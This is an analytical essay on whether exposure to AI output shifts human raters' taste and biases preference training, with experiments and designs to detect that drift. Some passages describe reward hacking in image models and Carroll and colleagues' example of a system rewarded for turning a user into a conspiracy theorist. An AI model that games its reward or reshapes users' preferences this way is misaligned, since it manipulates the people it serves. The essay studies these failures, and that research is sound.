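Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, extend this loop by letting users' preferences move a little towards the average features of the new model's output after each round. If the model trains only on its own chosen outputs, any type of image can take over completely if it starts with a big enough advantage in both the output and users' taste, even if it is no better in any other respect. Of these theories, this one comes closest to entrenchment through mere exposure.

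Their main experiment is less relevant to exposure than their theory. Simulated users started out preferring aeroplanes, and aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the users started out preferring cats, cats took over. But the users' taste moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. At first, about 90% of that output was not aeroplanes, so this shift slightly weakened their preference for aeroplanes. Ferbach and colleagues had already found the same takeover when taste stayed fixed.

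Wei and colleagues also prove that enough real data leads to a single outcome, whatever the starting conditions. At the settings in the image experiment, the proof applies only if at most about one in ten billion training pictures is generated. In practice, the categories kept nearly equal shares when a tenth of the pictures were generated. The choice of real pictures also made a difference. When it was weighted towards four threatened categories, each stayed above 8% of the output for 20 rounds, even though 67% of the training data was generated. All four fell below 8% when the real pictures were selected evenly and only half of the data was generated.

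These experiments had no human raters. They show that a drift in taste could support a feedback loop, but the size of the drift was an assumption.

### Which version of a person's taste should count

If an AI system changes what people like, it is unclear which of their preferences developers should try to satisfy. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to believe in them if he did. At first he values being shown one at −100, but once he believes in them, he values each further one at 100.

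A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives over time will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it has three or more choices to make, because the later gains in ratings outweigh the first loss. A system that always uses his initial ratings will not change his views. But if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compared eight objectives and found that each either encouraged influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be practical.

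A growing fondness for glossy pictures is much less serious, but it raises the same problem. A labeller's ratings in the first week and the sixth may both be sincere. Training on the later ratings could reward the generator for a taste its own output produced, but training only on the first week's ratings would ignore anything the labeller had learned since, and the people in Berlin came to like challenging portraits only after working at them.

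However, Bob's system benefits from changing his taste because it counts his future ratings. Developers usually train an image generator on the reward for each picture separately, so it isn't rewarded for making a rater easier to please later. Any change in taste would be a side effect. A chatbot trained to maximise a user's satisfaction over many conversations could have a stronger incentive to change what the user likes.

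### The "AI look" in image models

Researchers can test more directly whether training for aesthetic appeal creates a style by comparing image generators before and after that training. Guo and colleagues rewrote 300 ordinary image descriptions to ask for unattractive qualities such as blur, gloomy light or chaotic composition. Generators with aesthetic training often produced conventionally pretty pictures anyway. One of them, DanceFlux, was trained partly on scores from a model of human preferences. Another version of Flux, which the developer Krea had trained towards its own taste, followed the unusual requests much better.

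Reward models can also favor a picture that doesn't match the request. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the conference poster for the same work, reports a test in which models had to match a request for a negative emotion to the right version of an edited face. When the request was for anger, BLIP, which had no training on human preferences, chose correctly 96% of the time. ImageReward, which was built from BLIP using human preferences, was right 55% of the time, and HPSv3 was right only 19% of the time, usually picking the happy face instead.

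*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) names another such cue in its title. People liked smiles and attractive faces long before they saw AI images, so these biases are more likely to come from applying ordinary tastes too broadly than from exposure to a generator.

The poster describes a feedback loop that depends on exposure, in which polished images fill people's feeds, viewers come to regard the style as normal, and their ratings pass it on to the next model. Guo and colleagues do not measure this process. Their experiments support the narrower claim that aesthetic training can override what a user asks for.

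Developers have nevertheless noticed a recognisable look and tried to remove it. *RealGen* (2025) describes overly smooth skin in Qwen-Image's pictures, and an "AI plastic" feel and yellow-green cast in those from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. HPSv3 gave GPT-Image-1's pictures an average of 12.19, more than twice its score for *The Scream*, although scores for photographic images and an Expressionist painting are hardly comparable. RealGen's developers trained their generator to fool software that detects AI images. Evaluators not used in training also rated the results as realistic, and the results scored well for aesthetics.

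Removing the look does not always raise a model's scores. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a penalty for visible errors made pictures more realistic but could slightly lower their aesthetic scores because the colours were less saturated. The aesthetic scorers had apparently been giving higher scores to oversaturated pictures. The developers of the reward model trained on 5 million votes tried to avoid this kind of problem by randomly changing the brightness, contrast and saturation of its training images, which makes it harder for the model to score a picture by its colours alone.

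According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, Krea relied on a smaller preference dataset of its own because public ones had introduced a bias towards symmetry, soft textures and bland composition. In a passage quoted by *The Rise of Opinionated Models*, the company argues that "global" user preferences suit goals with a correct answer, such as legible text, but not aesthetics.

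The resulting model avoids oversaturated textures, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that people rated it about as highly as the company's closed FLUX1.1 [pro]. This is some evidence against a strong acquired taste for the AI look, since raters with that taste should have rated the new model lower. But the new model may have been better in other ways that made up for lacking that look.

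For Krea's next model, Lee, Millon and colleagues excluded AI-generated images from the initial training because even a small proportion biased the output (*Krea 2 Technical Report*). They think such images are easier to learn. One generator's style could therefore pass to another through training images, without anybody rating them. The researchers then used a small set of hand-picked images to correct excessive saturation and poor textures.

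Preference training caused a different fault in Krea's experiments, fine-grained visual artefacts. Methods such as direct preference optimisation widen the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected images. The model often did this by making both less likely, which pulled it away from its earlier training and eventually produced the artefacts. Because the algorithm caused them, they could have appeared even if raters disliked them.

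Krea collected its final human ratings only from its own staff, who knew the model's strengths and quirks. If repeated exposure to a model's output makes raters fonder of its style, Krea's staff were the most likely to be affected. Yet the company relied on them to refine a model meant to avoid a single default look. Krea's choice is weak evidence about exposure, because its staff presumably shared that goal from the start.

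Lee and colleagues also trained a language model to expand short prompts into detailed descriptions, rewarding it for the quality of the resulting images. They found that such a model can settle on "a single safe, high-reward house style". To prevent this, they added a reward for variety among the images. When they reduced the weight of that reward, the images quickly became more alike. The training relied on automated scores, so the style could narrow without any rater becoming more familiar with it.

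### Fine-tuning as a rival cause

A model may learn most of its house style during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training begins. If the example answers are alike, its own answers will be too. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) argue that this explains much of the sameness of AI writing.

Researchers asked models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families for stories that began "Once upon a time". A language model labelled each story on eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location and the genre, and the researchers measured how much the labels varied. Variety increased with model size among the base models, but generally decreased with size among the finished versions. Asking for several different stories at once increased variety, but not to the level of the base models.

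The finished models had gone through preference training as well as fine-tuning, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The researchers' own fine-tuning gives clearer evidence. The better a model fitted the example answers, the less varied its output became, and adding more examples reduced variety further. Larger models can fit the examples more closely, which may be why they lost more variety.

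Springer and colleagues then trained models to write a short plan, with labels such as topic and type of writing, before each text. Fine-tuning taught the models how to answer once they had a plan, but did not directly change how they chose plans. A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way recovered about 85% of the variety in stories that ordinary fine-tuning had removed, and the method required no change to the human ratings.

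Skobelev and colleagues seem to contradict this, because fine-tuning on people's survey answers made three of their four models more varied. They also prove that a model that closely matches its examples must be about as varied as they are. The two results are consistent if fine-tuning mainly copies the range of the examples, which was narrow in the first case and as wide as a national survey in Skobelev's.

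The results for OLMo-2 and Zephyr at each training stage partly support the rival view. Fine-tuning made their stories more predictable, but preference training brought them closer to a family style. Which stage matters more may depend on the feature as well as the model.

Preference training can narrow a model's output even when the ratings are unbiased. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that if 51% of people prefer one answer and a developer only maximises reward, the model will always give that answer. The usual penalty for drifting from the reference model prevents this extreme, but the result then depends on that model as well as on people's preferences.

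In the first worked example of training, raters preferred answer A 73% of the time, but the trained model would write it 88% of the time. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a reward for spreading probability across answers, so that the model would also write answer A 73% of the time.

This would stop training from exaggerating a bias but would not remove it from the ratings. If raters chose the more familiar of two equally funny jokes 55% of the time, the model would tell that joke 55% of the time, compared with 92% in the earlier example of standard training. In experiments with Llama 2, the method reduced the mismatch between the model's output and the reward model's preferences by about 29%.

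Fine-tuning and human taste partly overlap as causes, however. The loop that Ferbach and colleagues studied fine-tunes a model on examples that people picked from its earlier output. If developers choose their example answers this way, any liking that the people picking them have acquired for the house style will enter the model through the examples, before anyone collects comparisons for preference training.

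## How to separate familiarity from independent taste

Familiarity can distort ratings only if raters also have a taste that is independent of it. In the strictest sense, an independent taste is one that no exposure has formed, and no rater has one. Even Ana, the hypothetical rater who had never seen an AI image, had spent her life looking at photographs, posters and cereal boxes.

In a more modest sense, a taste is independent if the rated outputs have not shifted it. Ana's taste is independent of the image generator in this sense, though the cereal boxes have influenced it. Ben's may not be, since he has judged 10,000 of the generator's images. Whether the outputs have shifted someone's taste is a question about causes, so an experiment can test it. The feedback argument depends on this sense of independence.

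When people admire someone's independent judgement, they usually mean that the person's opinions hold up after comparison with other works, time and reflection. We can call this considered judgement. Ana could easily lack it and choose a glossy sunset that she would soon tire of. Ben may have acquired it by looking at so many sunsets. A developer who removed every effect of exposure from its ratings could therefore make them worse.

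### The objection that all taste is acquired

The search for independent taste may be misguided if people acquire all their tastes through exposure and AI is only the latest source of it. David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), treated exposure as a qualification for judging. In his account, someone new to an art has only a confused feeling about a work and can at most call the whole beautiful or ugly. With practice, they begin to notice the merits and faults of each part. Hume thought even a practised critic should go through an important work more than once, because of the "flutter or hurry of thought" at a first reading. He added that some florid and superficial beauty pleases at first but "soon palls upon the taste".

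On this view, Ben is the better judge and a company should prefer his ratings to Ana's. But Hume thought a critic needs good sense, delicate perception, freedom from prejudice and wide comparison as well as practice. He called a person who had never compared different kinds of beauty "totally unqualified" to give an opinion. A labeller who spends six weeks reading one model's stories gets a lot of practice but has little to compare them with.

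Hume took the joint verdict of good critics as the standard of taste. In *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, the philosopher Bence Nanay suggests that film critics may agree because they watched the same films when young. Many influential critics trained in the 1960s on European modernist cinema, and they now admire directors such as Béla Tarr and Abbas Kiarostami, whose films are composed in a similar way. Nanay concludes that agreement among critics is not good evidence for objective aesthetic value, but he does not claim to have shown that there is no such value.

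Hume's partial reply is that Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and Rome and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later, though they had grown up with very different books. But the later readers also met Homer at school, as an author they were supposed to admire, so their exposure was not entirely separate. Agreement in AI ratings likewise means more when the raters have different histories. Fifty labellers who have all spent a year using one chatbot could agree about its prose for the same reason as the film critics.

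Music is the usual example of a learned taste. Arielli (2018), in *Acquired Taste*, notes that children rarely take to jazz spontaneously but that adults can learn to appreciate it. He distinguishes discovering a taste, by coming to understand something, from constructing one, through habit or a wish to fit in. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, even for the listener.

In *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* (Madison and Schiölde, 2017), 15 people listened to 40 unfamiliar instrumental excerpts about once a day for four weeks. Musicians had sorted the excerpts into four levels of complexity, and the highest level was mostly jazz and progressive rock. Participants mostly listened while doing chores or driving, and rated the music at the 1st, 10th, 19th and 28th hearing. Liking rose at every level of complexity and showed no overall decline.

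In Madison and Schiölde's experiment, liking rose as much for simple pieces of music as for complex ones over repeated listening. They had expected something like a larger gain for the complex pieces, which take more learning to follow. The rise therefore looks more like an ordinary exposure effect than a result of learning to understand the music. Participants could also have given higher ratings as they got used to the task, and the experiment had no pieces heard only at the end to test for this. The best predictor of liking was whether participants already listened to similar music, but that could be partly because people seek out the kinds of music they like.

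Learning may still play a part in the enjoyment of more difficult music. According to *Atonal Music*, a review of why people enjoy music without a home key, listeners who hear many such pieces begin to form expectations about the style. They can then be pleasantly surprised when a piece departs from them, whereas a newcomer may hear only disorder. These experienced listeners are responding to something that was in the music before they learned to hear it.

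### When acquired liking is an error

The objection is right that a taste isn't defective because it was acquired, but acquired likings may not all be equally good evidence about a work. Exposure may help raters learn to see a work's qualities better, or it may make the work more pleasant without teaching them anything new about it.

Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* that suggests a way to separate familiarity from taste. Two men taste wine from a cask, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. A researcher could hide known faults in a set of stories, such as a character who knows something nobody has told him. If labellers who have read a lot of one model's fiction find more of these faults than newcomers do, they have learned to notice them. If they like the model's fiction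 more but find no more faults, familiarity is the more likely explanation. Both effects could occur together, so better fault-finding wouldn't prove that it caused the extra liking.

Learning should also raise liking for good work and lower it for bad work, as the University of Leeds researchers believed had happened with Millais and Kinkade. If liking rises for everything in a style, good or bad, the cause looks more like familiarity.

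Another test is whether a judgement lasts. On the philosophy blog Aesthetics for Birds, Nanay recalls seeing Antonioni's film *Blow-up* two or three times a week when he was young, and leaving the cinema in rapture. He now considers it Antonioni's worst film. Dozens of viewings did not give him a lasting judgement, though his later opinion could be the mistaken one.

Repeated exposure can also change how people rate chatbots. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 1,996 people rated how engaging and likeable they found AI models after conversations spread over a month. They preferred moderately warm and sociable models, but the appeal of this behaviour faded with continued exposure. The researchers concluded that short-term preferences, the kind developers typically use for training, overestimate people's long-term approval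 of such behaviour. Here, more exposure corrected a first impression, so ratings collected only from new users would have been misleading.

People also care about how they came by a taste. *Proleptic Reasons*, by the philosopher Agnes Callard, describes someone who sets out to appreciate classical music before she can fully grasp its value. She knows her appreciation is defective and wants to improve it, so she has a reason to welcome the change in her taste. A labeller paid to choose between two chatbot answers hasn't set out to change her taste. If the work leaves her fond of tidy endings, that fondness could be less her own, although most people also came to love their favourite childhood songs without deciding to.

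Whether an acquired liking counts as an error also depends on whose preferences the ratings are supposed to predict. It isn't necessarily an error when Midjourney fits its generator to a single user. If a company uses veteran labellers to predict what newcomers will enjoy, the same liking will bias the predictions, even if the veterans have excellent judgement. If raters are judging whether a medical answer is correct, their liking for its style should not affect the rating.

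### Whether ratings express preferences at all

All this assumes that a rater who clicks on an answer prefers it. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often untrue. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human ratings.) They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers.

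Ratings can be placed on a spectrum. At one end are non-attitudes, which people produce because the task demands a response and which carry no information about what they value. Next are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever is salient. These carry some information, but might change with different wording or on another day. At the far end are genuine preferences, which are stable and predict what people choose. Some ratings are instead measurement artefacts, which arise when the task fails, for example because a rater misreads it.

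Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for placing a rating on the spectrum. They look at whether (1) the rater scores the same item similarly at different times, (2) the rater scores equivalent items similarly when only the wording changes, (3) the order of presentation affects the answer, and (4) the rater takes a consistent position across different items about the same value.

The researchers applied versions of the first two checks to existing data. PRISM is a collection of people's scores for chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In 136 of 683 pairs of similar items, the same person gave the two items scores at least 15 points apart. In 44 of those 136 pairs, both items had the same prompt and answer. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected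 these cases for being inconsistent, so the counts don't mean that most ratings in PRISM are meaningless.

In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to nearly the same request in different words. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, so the inconsistency did not average out.

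Filtering may not have made the verdicts more accurate. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 can't be very inconsistent, so filtering for consistency could favour strict raters whether or not they are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

Checking whether a labeller is consistent does not show whether familiarity shaped their preferences. A labeller who has come to love lighthouse stories through repeated exposure may choose them every time, in any order and under any wording. That labeller would pass all four checks, and the spectrum would class the preference as genuine. Someone who scores greetings at random would fail the checks even if exposure had no influence on them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their consistency checks, which cannot detect raters who consistently interpret "helpful" in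 an unintended way.

Stability checks could hide an effect of familiarity. If a rater's score for one story rises from 50 to 70 over two months, the check will flag the rater as unreliable. A company that discards unstable raters will keep those whose taste changed before the first check. Looking at the direction of the changes would work better, because random inconsistency should move scores down about as often as up.

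### An experiment with two models

Random assignment can separate the effect of exposure from the taste raters already had. Suppose a researcher recruits people who have seen little AI output and randomly assigns each to spend two weeks judging pictures from generator A or generator B. The prompts, instructions and hours are the same for both groups. After a break of several days, everyone compares new pictures by A with new pictures by B, without being told which is which.

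If A wins 58% of comparisons among raters exposed to A and 52% among those exposed to B, exposure accounts for the 6-point gap, apart from chance. The average, 55%, estimates the preference for A when exposure is balanced. In a Bradley-Terry model, A's reward exceeds B's by 0.32 in the first group and 0.08 in the second. A company that collected ratings only from people who had worked on A would get 58% and overestimate A's appeal by 3 points relative to balanced exposure.

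A 6-point gap is easy to miss in a small experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of comparisons needed in each group is

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.84 × √(0.58 × 0.42 + 0.52 × 0.48))² / 0.06² ≈ 1,080

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. One square root measures how much the results would vary by chance if the groups were the same, and the other measures how much they would vary if the groups differed as expected. Halving the gap to 3 points would roughly quadruple the required sample size.

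The formula treats every comparison as independent, but one person's choices tend to be similar. If each rater makes m comparisons and the correlation between two choices by the same rater is c, the required total grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × c. With 50 comparisons each and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 3.45, so each group needs about 3,730 comparisons from 75 raters. Asking each rater for hundreds more would help little, because even with unlimited comparisons each group would need at least 54 people. Measuring everyone's preference before the two weeks, with different pictures, would reduce the number of people needed by accounting for some of the differences between them.

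Averaging the two groups balances their exposure but doesn't remove it. If the two generators affect people differently, the average would be a poor guide to what newcomers like. A third group that spends the two weeks judging human-made pictures can help reveal such a difference. The table gives three possible results, all compatible with 58% in group A and 52% in group B.

| Human-exposed group chooses A over B | Effect of exposure to A | Effect of exposure to B |
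|---|---|---|
| 55% | A gains 3 points | B gains 3 points |
| 52% | A gains 6 points | None |
| 50% | A gains 8 points | B loses 2 points, as raters tire of it |

In the last case, people without recent exposure to either generator have no preference, and the balanced figure of 55% is misleading. This reading assumes that the human pictures don't bias people towards A or B, which they might if the pictures looked more like A's.

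Both generators may also share a look that raters in both AI groups come to like. That liking would cancel out when raters compare A with B, so the final test should include human-made pictures too. If the AI-exposed groups choose AI pictures over human-made ones more often than the human-exposed group does, the difference combines the effects of seeing AI pictures and seeing human-made ones. Adding a fourth group that spends the two weeks on unrelated work could separate the two effects.

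Even the full experiment would not show whether the raters had learned something or only grown fond of a style. Adding pictures with hidden faults to the final test would help distinguish the two. It would also be important to keep testing people who quit rating early, because otherwise those who disliked A would be missing from group A's results.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. They chose immediately after the conversation, so the researchers worried that the shift might not last. They then ran a month-long study with OpenAI that randomly assigned people to different kinds of daily conversation. Choosing an AI confidant differs from liking a prose style, but a company could use a similar design to test taste.

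Comparison groups are essential because ratings can rise for other reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people rated a chatbot as increasingly competent and useful over successive sessions in every condition. A researcher who had studied only one version could have mistaken that rise for an effect of the chatbot's style.

### Cheaper checks

Most companies won't pay people to judge a rival's pictures for two weeks. A simpler check is to mix the same pairs, called anchor items, into a labeller's work every month or so. Because the pairs stay the same, a labeller who increasingly chooses the house style is judging them differently. Anchors can't identify the cause, which might be exposure, fatigue, new instructions or AI images that the labeller has seen elsewhere. The anchors also become familiar, so rotating several matched sets is better than reusing one.

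Individual ratings are also noisy. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, asked 30 people to rate photographs from 1 to 5, then to rate 45 of them again more than two weeks later. An AI system trained on each person's other ratings predicted the original scores to within about half a point on average, closer than the person's own second ratings. If a second rating typically differs from the first by 0.7 points, one person's average change over 45 photographs has a standard error of about 0.1. A drift of 0.1 would therefore be too small to detect in one labeller but detectable in the average of 30, provided nothing else had shifted all their ratings in the same direction.

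Comparing newcomers with veterans is quicker, but veterans are only the people who stayed. If half of 100 new labellers choose the house style 65% of the time and the other half choose it 45% of the time, the average is 55%. If half of the less enthusiastic group then quits, the average among the rest rises to 58%, even though nobody's taste has changed. Comparing veterans with their own first-week choices avoids this problem, but it doesn't rule out the effects of training or of changes in the model.

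Outsiders can rarely run either check because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, preference datasets do not reliably identify the rater. Knowing that raters are experts, like the writers Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited, does not replace a record of what they have been exposed to.

Adding human-made works to the comparison set lets raters vote for or against features that all of a model's outputs share. The human works need to match the AI ones in subject and quality, or the result will mostly reflect how they were chosen. This comparison alone can show whether raters like the shared features, but not whether exposure caused that preference. Testing that requires repeating the comparison over time or with groups that have seen different amounts of AI content.

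The cheapest correction requires no new ratings. Since Zhang and colleagues estimated how strongly typical wording raises a rating, a developer could subtract that amount from the reward:

corrected reward = reward − α × log(p)

where p is the answer's probability under a base model. The risk is that the estimate of α includes a legitimate preference for clarity. Take two answers with the same facts, one clear and one muddled, and suppose that raters reward the clear one by an extra 0.3 for its clarity and 0.1 because its wording is typical. They choose it 60% of the time. If the estimated correction attributes the whole 0.4 to typicality, the corrected reward treats the two answers as equals, although the clear one deserves to win about 57% of the time.

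Overcorrection can do more harm once training begins. Among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to p raised to the power 1 + (true α − estimated α)/β. If the estimate is too high by more than β, the exponent becomes negative, and the trained model gives the highest probability to the answers that were least likely under the base model, many of which will be gibberish. Subtraction also removes the taste for typical work that people like Ana had before they saw any AI output, so it can't separate that taste from the effects of exposure.

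Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest a safer target in their work on stylistic biases. They argue that a good reward model should favour a feature about as often as people do, even if that isn't half the time. By that standard, a reward model may keep preferring lists if people like lists. But AI judges chose flattering answers about 75–85% of the time, while people chose them about half the time, and that gap would need correcting.

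Setting the target this way still takes people's current preferences as the standard. If those people have spent a year reading chatbot answers, their fondness for lists may come partly from that exposure, and the corrected reward model will preserve it. A developer could instead set the target using people who have seen little of the model's output, and use experienced raters to find the faults that newcomers miss.
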